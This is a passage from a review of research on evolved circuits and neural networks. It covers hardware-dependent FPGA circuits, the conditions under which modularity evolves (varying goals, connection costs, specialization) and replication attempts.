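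The small size of the working core may have another cause. Thompson noted that algorithms of this kind can favour circuits that mutations rarely damage. A mutation in an unused cell does no harm, so a circuit that relies on fewer cells is more likely to have working offspring.

### Limits on reliability

During evolution, the temperature of the chip's case was about 31 °C, give or take 5 °C. The final circuit worked perfectly over that 10 °C range, which Layzell called small by conventional standards in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (1998). At 31 °C, it also handled tones not used during evolution, giving a steady output for any frequency above 4.5 kHz and the opposite output for any below 1.6 kHz.

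Heating or cooling the chip shifted these boundaries. Thompson placed a 60-watt light bulb near the chip to bring it to 43 °C, and the output for the 10 kHz tone began to flicker. Opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening brought the chip down to 23.5 °C, and the output for the 1 kHz tone flickered instead. The circuit's only time reference was the behaviour of its own components, which varies with temperature.

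Thompson also loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The previously fittest circuit lost about 7% of its fitness, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. Perfect performance returned after 100 more generations, about a fortieth of the time the original search had needed, so most of what the search had found carried over to the new region. However, adapting a circuit to do the same job on slightly different silicon is a much smaller change than adapting it to a new goal.

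### Oscillators, a radio and a soldering iron

Layzell built a different test bed, the Evolvable Motherboard, a large matrix of electronic switches into which an experimenter can plug any components. In one experiment, the components were ten transistors, and the goal was a circuit that oscillated at 25 kHz without any capacitors. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*, Bird and Layzell (2002) report that 10 of 20 runs succeeded, coming within 1% of the target frequency. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. A simulated circuit that included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected failed to oscillate.

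Some of the other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. Random circuits of transistors almost never oscillate, so Layzell had to reward the strength of the output signal even when it was only noise, and this also rewarded amplifiers. Some circuits had apparently amplified radio signals from nearby computers, with tracks on the circuit board serving as the aerial. These signals stayed stable long enough to earn a good score during the 2-millisecond test. In many of the non-oscillating circuits, the output voltage rose when a hand came close.

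Other circuits depended on the laboratory in different ways. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because current flowed to ground through it. Layzell confirmed this by adding an equivalent resistance to a simulated circuit, which then worked. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a nearby soldering iron. Reloading these circuits restarted them, whether the iron was on or off, but they failed if the switches were set in a different order. Bird and Layzell suspected that they depended on an initial electric charge.

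These cases concern the boundary between a circuit and its surroundings. Engineers treat the labelled inputs and outputs as the interface, but the algorithm received only a score, so it favoured circuits that used any physical influence that raised the score. A circuit that picks up a stray radio signal may or may not have separable parts, so these cases provide little evidence about modularity within a circuit.

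Researchers at Bell Labs independently found similar problems. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) describes oscillators evolved on FPGAs whose frequencies varied with temperature and with the particular piece of silicon. The oscillators met the scoring criterion by matching a harmonic of the target frequency.

### Evolution across several chips and temperatures

Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and scoring its performance across all these conditions. A circuit that relied on one chip's peculiarities would score badly. Thompson later called such a test environment the "Evolvatron". The Sussex group pursued the idea in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (Thompson and Layzell, 2000), and a later paper from Sussex reports that the approach met with "some success".

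*Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers* (Garvie, Flascher and colleagues, 2020) reports a small controlled test in which a chip with a 16 × 16 array of configurable transistors had to steer a robot away from obstacles. In ten runs, the algorithm tested candidates only on the top half of the chip. All ten runs produced controllers that worked there but failed on the bottom half, where one made the robot spin on the spot. In ten more runs, each trial took place on a randomly chosen half, and all ten final controllers worked on both.

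The contrast is clear, but the second set of controllers had already been tested on both halves during evolution. Garvie and colleagues had only one chip, so they could not check whether varied testing produces circuits that work on unfamiliar hardware. Success on both halves also does not imply modularity, since a circuit can tolerate small differences between transistors and still have parts that depend heavily on one another.

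Varying the test conditions also removed a dependence on earlier tests. In early runs on a word-recognition task, some circuits scored better after repeated tests, probably because stray charge built up in the chip. These circuits spread through the population until a new candidate discharged the chip, and then fitness suddenly dropped. Loading random configurations between tests solved the problem.

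Garvie and colleagues also found evidence that the chip's physical behaviour was useful. With the transistors active, the search found good obstacle avoiders in about 250 generations. It never found one in 12,000 generations when they bypassed the transistors, or when they replaced the chip with a simulated array of simple threshold units. A simulated array whose units had internal dynamics succeeded in 5 of 10 runs. These comparisons changed what the parts could do but left the search free to make them depend on each other, so they don't measure the disadvantage of modularity either.

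Another option is to evolve the circuit again when conditions change. NASA Tech Briefs (2004) describes a logic gate evolved at 27 °C that misbehaved as the temperature rose to 180 °C. The search then found a replacement. *High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery* (Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues, 2004) reports using the same approach at up to 280 °C. Evolving the circuit again restores its function, but the replacement may depend just as heavily on the new conditions.

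### Repetitions on newer hardware

Few researchers could repeat Thompson's experiment because the manufacturer discontinued the chip, and later FPGAs had secret configuration formats. This changed after engineers worked out the format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40, and demonstrated their work in 2015. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021), Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter used this chip to evolve clockless circuits on a block of 96 cells.

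Researchers evolved an oscillator over 100 generations with a population of 50, then loaded the best circuit onto three other chips of the same model. It produced no measurable output on two of them and oscillated at about 30 kHz on the third, a very different frequency from the original. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output died, and normal behaviour returned when the chip cooled. After refrigeration at 7 °C, the circuit took several minutes to start working.

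Whitley and colleagues also designed a simple unclocked oscillator by hand and ran it on four chips, where its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6%. Some dependence on the chip is therefore normal for circuits without a clock, even hand-designed ones. The evolved oscillator was far more sensitive to the chip, but this comparison includes only one evolved circuit, which was unstable even on its original chip, where its frequency could be off target by up to 100 Hz.

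As of 2021, they were still working on reproducing the tone discriminator. *Evolution in Materio* describes a looser repetition, in which a search configured a physical material instead of an FPGA to distinguish 100 Hz from 5 kHz. The search produced a working discriminator, but not on every attempt.

### How common the effect is

Dependence on particular hardware is probably common when a search tests unclocked circuits on a single device. Separate groups have reported it on different chips, and it appeared in all ten of Garvie and colleagues' single-half runs. If fewer than 74% of such runs produced circuits that failed to transfer, ten failures in ten runs would happen less than 5% of the time. That estimate applies only to one task on one chip. The rate could be much lower for clocked digital circuits, whose designers ensure that small timing differences don't matter.

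There is much less evidence about how often evolved circuits are non-modular. Thompson's discriminator came from one run and became famous because it was so strange. Unlike the retina problem, the task also has no obvious division into subtasks, so an entangled solution doesn't show that the search missed a natural modular one.

Layzell's 1998 report describes a more relevant example, a crossover filter that John Koza and colleagues evolved in simulation. A crossover filter sends low notes to one loudspeaker and high notes to another, and engineers normally build it as two independent filters. The evolved version had numerous connections between the two halves. This is again only one circuit, but unknown properties of silicon can't explain the connections, because the circuit evolved in simulation.

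Other evolved circuits have been easier to explain. Thompson evolved a 4 kHz oscillator in a simulation of 100 fast logic gates, again without a clock. Analysis showed that it combined two rapid oscillations of nearly equal frequency, which drifted in and out of step at a much slower rate. Musicians use the same effect, known as beats, to tune instruments.

In *Explorations in design space* (1999), Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum hypothesized that conventional methods consider only limited regions of the space of possible circuits and that evolutionary algorithms can explore some of the rest. A few well-analysed circuits are enough to support a claim about what such algorithms can do. But estimating how often they produce entangled designs requires many runs on a task with a known division into subtasks, and measuring the modularity of every result, including the uninteresting ones.

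## Evolution experiments with fixed and varying goals

Simulated evolution is easy to repeat, so an experimenter can run the same search dozens of times on a task that divides neatly into parts and measure every result. Kashtan and Alon did this in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), comparing searches with a fixed goal to searches whose goal kept changing. Much of the later work on the subject responds to their findings.

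### Logic circuits

Their simplest designs were circuits of NAND gates. A NAND gate has two inputs and outputs 0 only when both are 1, and engineers can build any logic function from enough of them. Each circuit had four inputs (x, y, z and w) and one output. There were two goals:

- the AND goal, (x XOR y) AND (z XOR w),
- the OR goal, (x XOR y) OR (z XOR w).

XOR outputs 1 only when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Both goals contain the same subtasks, comparing x with y and z with w, and differ only in how they combine the answers. Researchers call objectives that alternate in this way *modularly varying goals*.

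With a fixed goal, 36 of 50 runs found a perfect circuit, and the circuits had a Qm of 0.12, not far above chance. When the goal switched every 20 generations, all 50 runs succeeded and Qm was 0.54. The difference in success is unlikely to be luck. If both kinds of run were equally reliable, all 14 failures would occur in the fixed-goal runs only about once in 50,000 experiments.

The circuits that evolved under varying goals had a module for each comparison and a small final part that combined the two answers. When the goal switches, only the final part has to change, whereas an entangled circuit may need changes throughout. To compute AND, one gate takes the NAND of the two answers and a last gate inverts the result. If a spare gate already inverts the second answer, moving two connections is enough to compute OR instead. The first gate now takes both its inputs from the first answer, which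 inverts it, and the last gate takes one input from the first gate and the other from the spare gate.

These small changes matter because the two goals require different outputs for 8 of the 16 possible inputs. Just after a switch, a circuit that was perfect for the previous goal gets half the answers right, and the population has 20 generations to adapt. Kashtan and Alon suggested that repeated switching moves a population towards a region of the search space where good solutions to each goal lie close together, and that this region seems to contain the modular networks.

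Switching goals may also free searches that would otherwise get stuck, an explanation Lorenz and colleagues attribute to later work by Kashtan's group. For instance, a circuit that always outputs 0 gets 12 of 16 answers right under the AND goal, even though it ignores its inputs. Under the OR goal it gets only 4 right, so selection will soon eliminate it.

In follow-up simulations with the hardest logic-circuit goals, switching between related goals made the search about 95 times faster, with a standard error of 45. Alternating with randomly chosen goals made it about 45 times faster in one arrangement and no faster in another. Because unrelated goals can sometimes help a stuck population improve too, a search that speeds up under changing goals has not necessarily found modules.

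Modularity depended on the goals being related. When Kashtan and Alon switched between goals that shared no subtasks, modules did not appear. Lorenz and colleagues call the usual result of such switching "evolutionary confusion".

Circuits that had become modular under switching goals quickly lost their modules when the goal was fixed again. The 2009 linear model also predicts that modules disappear under a fixed goal, but it predicts a slow loss.

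### Counting gates

Kashtan and Alon argued that modular circuits are less optimal than non-modular ones, and Kashtan later wrote in a doctoral thesis that modular systems are sub-optimal but adapt quickly. If "less optimal" means that a modular circuit needs more gates, anyone can check the claim by counting the gates in both kinds of circuit.

XOR takes four NAND gates. One computes n = NAND(x, y), two more compute NAND(x, n) and NAND(y, n), and the fourth takes the NAND of those two results. AND takes two gates and OR takes three. A modular circuit therefore needs

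- 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 gates for the AND goal,
- 4 + 4 + 3 = 11 gates for the OR goal.

Circuits that evolve under a fixed goal typically have about 10 gates, so an entangled design saves about one gate in eleven on the OR goal and none on the AND goal.

This makes it hard to attribute the loss of modules in general to better performance. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, wrote that under a constant goal a modular network soon gains connections that make it less modular but fitter. But a circuit that already gives all 16 correct answers can't become more accurate. It could become fitter by shrinking if the search rewards small size, but on the AND goal the modular circuit is already about as small as the competing circuits.

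The explanation that entangled circuits outnumber modular ones fits the AND goal better, because a population would then drift away from a modular circuit even if it gained nothing by doing so. The gate counts aren't conclusive, since "about 10" is a typical figure and some evolved circuits may be smaller. An entangled circuit might also have another advantage, such as surviving more mutations. But on this evidence, a modular circuit needs at most one more gate than an entangled one, and only for one of the two goals.

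### Retina networks

Kashtan and Alon also evolved small neural networks on the retina problem. The fixed goal was the usual "left and right", and the varying goal alternated between that and "left or right". Qm was 0.15 with the fixed goal and 0.35 with the varying one, a smaller increase than in the circuits. The modular networks resembled the two-detector design, and only a small final part changed each time the goal switched.

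The population consisted of 600 four-layer networks. The original set-up also divided the search among several islands, separate populations that evolved in parallel. Every 10 generations, each island received copies of the 50 best networks from each of the others, which replaced networks that selection had eliminated.

The paper also reports on network motifs, which are small wiring patterns that occur more often than chance would predict. Two were common in the modular networks: the "bi-fan", in which two units both feed the same two others, and the "diamond", in which one unit feeds two others that both feed a fourth. Other patterns were rarer than in random networks. A network can contain many motifs without having modules, so this result is best treated as a separate finding.

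### A failed replication

In 2022, a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme open to newcomers, tried to reproduce these results. John Wentworth mentored the project, which bears directly on his view that evolved systems come to mirror the structure of their environment. The team tried only the retina networks, because the circuits were harder to implement.

The replication failed. Networks were non-modular under both the fixed and the varying goal, across a range of mutation rates, population sizes and selection strategies. The team had changed parts of the original set-up, for example by using a simpler method of choosing parents. They thought these small changes should not matter if the effect was as general as the 2005 paper implied, but they called their conclusions tentative and were still working on a closer replication.

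The selection method can strongly affect modularity, at least in other models. Qin, Gedeon and McKay (2018), in *Why Don't the Modules Dominate?*, re-implemented a well-known simulation of gene networks in which modularity normally rises partway through. Modularity fell instead when they used a standard algorithm that always kept its ten best networks and chose parents in small tournaments. It rose as in the original when they stopped automatically keeping the best networks and gave each network a chance of reproducing in proportion to its fitness.

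Yet Clune and colleagues reproduced the retina result in 2013 with a different selection method. They varied the goals on nearly the same task and used mutations much like those of 2005, but their algorithm picked each parent from a random pair. Varying the goals made their networks modular, and at the best rate of change the effect was about as strong as that of a connection cost. The effect was weak when the goal changed too slowly. There has therefore been one independent success, followed by one independent failure.

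According to *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, the effect also appears only at certain rates of change and can fail to appear in other types of network. Clune and colleagues described the environments that had produced modular neural networks as "carefully constructed".

The 2022 project produced no comparable test of the logic circuits, which is unfortunate because the effect was larger in the circuits. The team later listed this test among the experiments they hoped someone else would run, and mentioned that Kashtan still had the original code and was happy to share it.

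### Designs tuned to one switch

The team had defined a change of goal as modular if some network does well on the old goal, another does well on the new one, and the two differ only in the parameters of a single module. If that module holds a tenth of the parameters, the search has to explore only a tenth as many dimensions after each switch, so a modular network should adapt faster.

The definition is too broad for networks with many idle parameters. If a network uses only 10% of its parameters, any two goals count as modular variations of each other, because one can change the working 10% and leave the other 90% alone. Ignoring idle parameters would probably fix this, but it would require a definition of "idle".

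A worse problem is that the argument compares a modular network with a typical entangled one, and selection may not pick a typical one. If the goal alternates between the same two options hundreds of times, the search may find an entangled network that is very good at that particular switch.

A non-modular network could also adapt quickly when the goal switches. Suppose a retina network has one unit that turns on when there is an object on at least one side, and another that turns on only when there are objects on both. Each unit depends on all eight pixels, and neither indicates which side an object is on. The number of these units that are on always equals the number of sides with an object, so a final unit that adds them up gives the "and" answer with a threshold of two and the "or" answer with a threshold of one. The network can adapt to each switch between these goals by changing only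 that threshold, which is as quick as a modular network could be.

Such a network would be unable to adapt if the question became whether there is an object on the left but not on the right, whereas a network with two separate detectors would need only a new final unit. The team therefore proposed sampling each new goal from a large set of goals that share the same subtasks, without repeating a combination, so that a design tuned to one particular change of goal would have no advantage. They also proposed a version for networks trained by gradient descent.

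The evidence is mixed on whether varying goals only tune designs to switch between those particular goals. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes simulated gene networks whose goals switched every 50 generations. Some of their connections became persistently sensitive, which is roughly what one would expect if a mutation in one of a few places could flip a network from one goal to the other. But in simulations of logic circuits and folded RNA, designs evolved under recombined subgoals also adapted quickly to new goals made of the same subgoals, which a design tuned to one switch should not be able to do.

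The hypothesis also has to explain why repeated switching between two goals did produce modules in the 2005 circuits and the 2013 networks. It might hold in some set-ups and not others. The team acknowledged a less interesting possibility, that their search could not find modular solutions. Starting the search from a hand-built modular network could help distinguish the two explanations. If the modules disappeared under switching goals, the search would be moving away from modular solutions, and if they persisted, it had probably just failed to find them.

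Unpredictable goals may not reliably produce modularity either. *Breakdown of Modularity in Complex Networks* argues that modularity breaks down when a system moves from a familiar environment to a less predictable one. Its examples include metabolic networks in highly fluctuating environments and software whose requirements constantly change. This is compatible with the view that changing goals favor modularity if the effect depends on whether the subtasks stay the same. Modules should be useful when new goals recombine old subtasks, but existing modules become useless when the subtasks themselves keep changing.

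### Modularity in living organisms

Kashtan and Alon applied their modularity measure to three biological networks: the genes that regulate each other in the bacterium *E. coli*, the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, and the signalling pathways of human cells. All three are modular by that measure, but this doesn't establish that varying goals made them so. Testing that explanation requires comparing organisms whose environments vary by different amounts.

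Parter and colleagues ranked 117 species of bacteria by how variable their habitats are, from those that live only inside or on a host, through specialized and aquatic species, to those that live in several kinds of environment or in soil. They then computed Qm for each species' metabolic network, in which the nodes are chemicals and the connections are the reactions between them.

Modularity rose with habitat variability, with a correlation of 0.63. Species from variable habitats also had modules that matched recognized functions, such as making amino acids, while the modules of host-bound species tended to mix several functions.

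The bacterium *Buchnera* resembles the circuits that lost their modules. Its relative *E. coli* moves between its host and the outside world, and keeps separate pathways for making histidine (an amino acid) and purines (components of DNA), although both pathways produce an intermediate chemical in common. *Buchnera* lives inside aphids and supplies them with amino acids, so it always has to make histidine. Its two pathways have partly merged, and the purine pathway relies on the histidine pathway for the shared chemical.

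The statistical evidence is weaker than the correlation of 0.63 between habitat variability and modularity suggests. Species in variable habitats also have larger networks, and when Parter and colleagues controlled for size with a partial correlation, the figure fell to 0.24, reducing the variation explained from about 40% to about 6%. A different control, which shrank every network to 60 nodes, left the correlation at 0.59. Only 12 of the 117 species belonged to the specialized, aquatic and soil-dwelling groups, so the result comes mostly from comparing host-bound bacteria with bacteria that can live in more than one setting.

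The correlation then disappeared with better data. Takemoto (2013), in *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, repeated the analysis on 115 of the species. The rank correlation between modularity and habitat variability was 0.31 with the older version of the reaction database and −0.03 with the updated version.

The update had enlarged the networks by an average of 59% in chemicals and 69% in connections. In species from variable habitats, more of the new reactions linked chemicals already in the network, which tends to make modules less distinct, whereas in host-bound species the update more often added new chemicals and pathways. Takemoto concluded that the original pattern probably reflected gaps in the data, but allowed that a better definition of habitat variability might still reveal an effect.

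Even a solid correlation would not establish the direction of causation. *Convergent evolution of modularity in metabolic networks through different community structures* raises the possibility that modular species adapt more easily and so spread into more habitats. The *Buchnera* example avoids some of these problems because it concerns an identifiable change in particular pathways, but it is a single case.

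### Specialization as another route to modules

Some parts of organisms are modular even though there is no obvious, repeated change in the demands on them. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010) gives the example of the genes that lay out the segments of a fruit fly's body. Changing environmental demands on the segments seem unlikely to explain why these genes stay separate from others.

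One proposal is that modules arise when the same genes have to produce different activity patterns in different places. For example, the cells of a leaf and a flower contain the same genes, but some are active in both and others in only one. A connection between a gene whose activity must stay the same and one whose activity must change tends to disturb one of them, so selection should remove the connection.

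Their model has 10 genes, each either active or inactive. A matrix records whether each gene activates, represses or ignores each of the others, and a gene is active at the next step if its inputs add up to more than zero. A network scores well if it settles into a target pattern from starting points in which each gene has a 15% chance of being wrong. Fitness is

f = 1 − e^(−3g)

where g is the average, over 500 starting points, of (1 − D/D_max)⁵, and D is the number of genes that end up in the wrong state. A perfect network has g = 1 and a fitness of about 0.950. With several target patterns, fitness is the average over them.

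Each of 200 populations evolved for 500 generations towards pattern I, then for 1,500 generations towards patterns I and II together. Five genes had the same state in both patterns, and the other five had opposite states. Modularity rose in most populations after pattern II was added. In one example, Q rose from 0.18 to 0.39 and the rescaled score from −0.1 to 0.7. This rescaled score is not comparable with the bacterial ones, because Espinosa-Soto and Wagner used the most modular of 1,000 random networks as their maximum. The two modules tended to match the two sets of genes.

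The controls support the proposed cause:

- Modularity did not rise without selection for pattern II.
- It did not rise when all ten genes had opposite states in the two patterns, although every population still produced networks capable of both.
- It rose again when selection added a third pattern that split the genes into smaller groups.

Once the modules had evolved, populations acquired a fourth pattern much faster if it recombined the modules' states than if it was random.

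The goal in the main experiment stayed fixed from generation 500 onwards, and the modules were still there 10,000 generations later. This is an exception to the rule that fixed goals produce entangled designs, but it fits the linear model, where a fixed goal with enough independent examples can also produce modules. Like that model, the gene network has only one matrix, whereas a retina network has intermediate layers that can mix signals and then unmix them. That may be why 256 examples of correct behaviour don't make a retina network modular.

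If bacteria in changing habitats are more modular, specialization could also explain why. A bacterium that meets several environments has to respond differently to each with the same genes, whether or not it is still evolving. In *Environmental versatility promotes modularity in genome-scale metabolic networks* (2011), Samal, Wagner and Martin explored the similar idea that metabolic modules are a by-product of having to sustain life in more than one chemical environment.

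Other groups have reproduced the main result, but it depends on details of the model. The *Whack-a-Mole* simulations matched it under the original assumptions, but modularity did not rise in two variants that combined those assumptions with features of another model. The original mutation rule also keeps networks sparse. By Qin and colleagues' formula, gains and losses of connections balance when each gene has two regulators. Sparsity can't be the whole cause, since modularity did not rise in the controls, but it may be necessary.

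Qin and colleagues found that favouring the current best networks more strongly generally made the results less modular. The final modularity score, Q, averaged 0.34 with no protected elite and 0.27 with ten protected networks. Choosing parents from tournaments of two gave 0.37, and tournaments of ten gave 0.28. Testing networks on the same starting points in every generation, instead of drawing new ones, also seemed to lower modularity.

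In their most surprising experiment, they took 40 networks with high fitness but low modularity and deleted every connection between the two groups of genes. Fitness rose in 24 of them. One network improved from 0.9472 to 0.9502, the highest score the formula allows, after losing a fifth of its connections. The search had not found these better, fully modular designs, even though they were only a few deletions away and the mutation rule favoured deletions at that density.

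Here, at least, better performance does not explain why the search ended up with entangled networks. Qin and colleagues had no complete explanation. Part of the reason may be that selection was too weak to remove slightly harmful connections. When parents reproduce in proportion to fitness, a network with a fitness of 0.9502 has only about 0.3% more offspring than one at 0.9472. In a population of 100, chance tends to outweigh any advantage much below 1%, and drawing new starting points in every generation adds noise to the scores.

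## Evolution experiments with connection costs and different mutation rules

Penalizing every connection, harmful or not, is one way to strengthen selection against surplus connections. Real connections usually carry such a penalty because they have to be built and maintained, and signals take energy to send and time to arrive.

According to Clune and colleagues, the idea that saving on wiring might produce modules as a side effect goes back to Santiago Ramón y Cajal, a founder of neuroscience. In 1992, Jacobs and Jordan reported that simulated networks became more modular when they learned under pressure to keep connections short, but in 2001 Bullinaria could not reproduce this with other learning algorithms.

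### Retina networks with a connection cost

Clune and colleagues evolved 50 populations for performance alone and another 50 for both high performance and low connection cost. Every run used the goal "left and right" and lasted 25,000 generations. A network's connection cost was the sum of the squared lengths of its connections. The pixels and the output had fixed positions, and a program placed the other units to minimize this sum.

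The algorithm gave performance more weight than cost. Each time it compared two networks, it had a 75% chance of using only performance. Otherwise, one network beat the other if it was better on one criterion and no worse on the other.

| | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median performance | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right pixels in different modules | 0% of runs | 56% of runs |
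| One unit always right about the left side, another about the right | 0% of runs | 39% of runs |
| Median generations to adapt from "and" to "or" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "or" to "and" | 222.5 | 12 |

A performance of 0.98 means about five wrong answers out of 256. Only 64 of the images have objects on both sides, so a network that always answers no scores 0.75, which makes 0.98 further from perfect than it sounds.

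The connection cost improved performance even though it gave the search something else to optimize. Clune and colleagues suggest this happened because networks evolved with the cost had fewer units and connections, and so fewer parameters to tune. A mutation in a modular network also disturbs only part of it. Non-modular networks can reach a performance of 1.0 too, but most searches without the cost did not find one that did.

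The adaptation test used only networks that already had a perfect score on the first goal. Collecting 50 of them for the "and" goal took 110 runs with the connection cost and 320 without it. A thousand copies of each network then evolved towards the other goal, in each of 50 trials per network. The cost still applied after the switch, so the comparison combines the benefit of a network's structure with any benefit of the cost itself. But the cost had little time to act in three generations, so structure probably accounts for most of the difference.

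Penalizing the number of connections also favors modular solutions in the two-layer problem AB = G, where a penalty on squared connection strength doesn't distinguish them from entangled ones. With two signals, the modular solution needs four connections, while a solution that mixes and then unmixes both signals needs eight.

### Whether entangled networks are better or only more common

To find out why selection for performance alone doesn't produce modules, Clune and colleagues mapped the best performance they could find at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They used a search that rewarded networks for performing well and for differing in connection cost and modularity from networks it had already found. They couldn't use random sampling because none of more than two billion random networks performed well.

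Perfect networks, both modular and non-modular, appeared throughout the map, with some exceptions. One was the corner with high connection costs and low modularity, where many of the runs that didn't penalize connections had ended. Among perfect networks with a connection cost below about 125, those with lower costs were more modular, and those with the lowest costs were highly modular.

The map is fairly strong evidence that better performance isn't why searches produce entangled networks on this task. Entangled networks can't be more accurate than a modular network that gets every image right, and the searches that produced them usually did worse. The map is weaker evidence on whether entangled networks are more numerous, because it records only the best network found at each point, so a point with a thousand perfect networks would look the same as a point with one.

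In *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016) generated 20,000 random networks for each possible number of connections, from 11 to 58. The networks with more connections tended to be less modular. There are also about 130,000 times as many ways to choose 29 of the 58 possible connections as to choose 11, before counting the strengths each connection could have. This supports the explanation that evolution tends to find non-modular networks because there are more of them, though neither the sample nor the count was limited to networks that work.

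In another 2013 experiment, Clune and colleagues repeated the search without a connection cost but made mutations up to ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one. If populations had been drifting freely among equally good networks, this bias should have reduced the number of connections. It didn't, and it didn't produce modules either. Presumably, removing a connection from an entangled network usually made it worse, so selection kept the connections in place.

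The search may therefore get stuck among entangled networks even when better modular ones exist. *The relative efficiency of modular and non-modular networks of different size* (Tosh and McNally, 2015) compared three fixed wiring layouts. The modular layout performed worse than one of the other two in networks of 25 units, but usually matched or outperformed both in networks of 145 units. *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?* (Tosh, 2016) found that this advantage alone did not lead large networks to evolve modules.

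Tosh let mutations switch individual connections on and off, and tried many variations of the set-up. In one, the search began with no connections between the inputs and the middle layer. In another, lost connections could never return. Every search that used these small mutations ended in a non-modular design.

Duplicating a whole network looked more promising. Tosh trained a small network with eight inputs, duplicated it, trained the result, and repeated these steps until there were 16 modules. Performance held up well enough for Tosh to call this a viable path. But only the connection strengths could change between duplications, so the simulation did not test whether the modules would survive mutations that add connections between them.

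### Controls and related experiments

Clune and colleagues ran several controls to find out which feature of the cost mattered:

- Charging for the number of connections, regardless of length, gave similar results.
- Replacing the cost with a random number for the search to maximize raised neither modularity nor performance, so the benefit did not come just from having a second objective.
- Shuffling the positions of the pixels at the start of each run made little difference. This matters because the left-hand pixels normally sit side by side, so a charge for length could by itself favour a split between left and right. With shuffled pixels, median performance was still 1.0 and Q was 0.35.
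- On the task of saying whether any four pixels were on, the cost still raised Q, though to a lower level than on the ordinary retina problem.

The last control shows that a connection cost makes wiring look more modular even when the task offers no neat division.

The results also held in other tasks. With five separate XOR problems to solve at once, or with XOR problems nested inside one another, nearly every run with the connection cost produced separate modules for the subproblems, and almost no run without it did. Combining the cost with varying goals produced more modularity than either did alone. With the cost alone, however, an experimenter doesn't have to find a suitable rate for changing the goals.

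In *The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems*, another research group that had read a preprint of the 2013 paper tested the idea on networks that link the parts of a computer chip. These networks also became more modular when the fitness function gave cost more weight. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* describes simulated animals that had to learn different associations in summer and winter. Over 100 runs, adding a connection cost raised both modularity and performance, and the animals learned faster in their first year. Connection costs may have a similar effect under gradient descent, since networks in *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) became more modular under a stronger penalty on long connections.

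### Sparse networks and high scores

A connection cost makes networks sparser, which can raise Q by itself. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* (Espinosa-Soto, 2018) measured this effect in random networks of ten nodes. The average Q was 0.278 for networks with 20 connections and 0.135 for those with 50. The difference almost disappeared when each network was scored against random ones with the same number of connections.

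The scores of 0.18 and 0.42 in the retina experiment are raw Q values for networks with different numbers of connections, so sparseness alone probably accounts for part of the gap. Sparseness is a weaker explanation for the functional results. There are 35 ways to divide eight pixels into two groups of four, and only one of them separates left from right, so random sparse wiring would not produce that division in more than half the runs. It would also rarely produce a pair of units that are always right about their own side.

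Espinosa-Soto used simulations and data on real networks to test whether sparseness explains modularity in gene networks. Sparseness was not a sufficient explanation, since gene networks were more modular than random networks with as many connections, nor a necessary one, since dense networks could also evolve modules. But it did amplify the effect of selecting for additional patterns of gene activity, the specialization mechanism that Espinosa-Soto had earlier studied with Wagner.

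Connection cost can also fall without networks becoming more modular. In *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos*, Dehghani (2026) evolved networks to predict a chaotic system, without penalizing connections. Connection cost fell steeply over the generations, while modularity stayed within a narrow middle range. This is weak evidence about evolution in general, because the search controlled only five settings, such as the size of the network and the number of connections per unit. A random process chose the connections themselves, so selection had little opportunity to build modules.

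### Hierarchy

Mengistu and colleagues tested whether a connection cost would cause evolution to produce modules made of smaller modules, as engineers often do. Their main task had three stages: combine eight inputs in pairs with AND, combine the four results in pairs with XOR, and combine the last two with AND. As in the retina problem, the score depended only on the final answer. They ran evolution 30 times with the cost and 30 times without it.

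Hierarchy was measured by how unevenly influence is spread through a network, where a unit's influence depends on how much of the network its signals can reach. Networks evolved with a connection cost were more hierarchical and more modular than those evolved without one. They also reached solutions in fewer generations, although both groups ended up with similar performance. In the networks evolved with the cost, single units or groups of units computed the intermediate AND and XOR results, whereas networks evolved without it tended to mix all the inputs together in the first layer.

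Because modularity and hierarchy usually rise together, Mengistu and colleagues ran another set of searches that rewarded performance, low connection cost and low modularity. The resulting networks were about as non-modular as those evolved for performance alone, but they were more hierarchical, solved more of the subproblems and adapted faster to a new task.

This makes the 2013 adaptation results harder to interpret, because networks with low connection costs can adapt faster even when they are not modular. Mengistu and colleagues attribute the advantage to hierarchy, but acknowledge that sparseness could explain some or all of it, since a sparse network has fewer connections to change. Nobody has cleanly separated the effects of modularity, hierarchy and sparseness.

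A connection cost alone was also not enough for the search to work. Mengistu and colleagues had to add a reward for behaving differently from the rest of the population, because without it neither set of searches reliably produced working networks.

### Rewarding structure directly

Experimenters can also reward modularity directly. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* compares three such rewards on the retina problem, with 50 runs each. The first rewards a high Q, the second rewards matching a division the user recommended (here, left pixels from right pixels), and the third rewards dividing the network differently from others in the population.

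Rewarding the modularity score Q produced the highest Q scores, but only 22% of the final networks separated left from right, compared with 92% when the recommended division was rewarded. In a very similar set-up with a connection cost, 56% of networks did, so penalizing connections may be a better way to get useful modules than rewarding Q. The comparison is loose, however, because the connection cost affected selection only a quarter of the time, while the structural rewards applied throughout.

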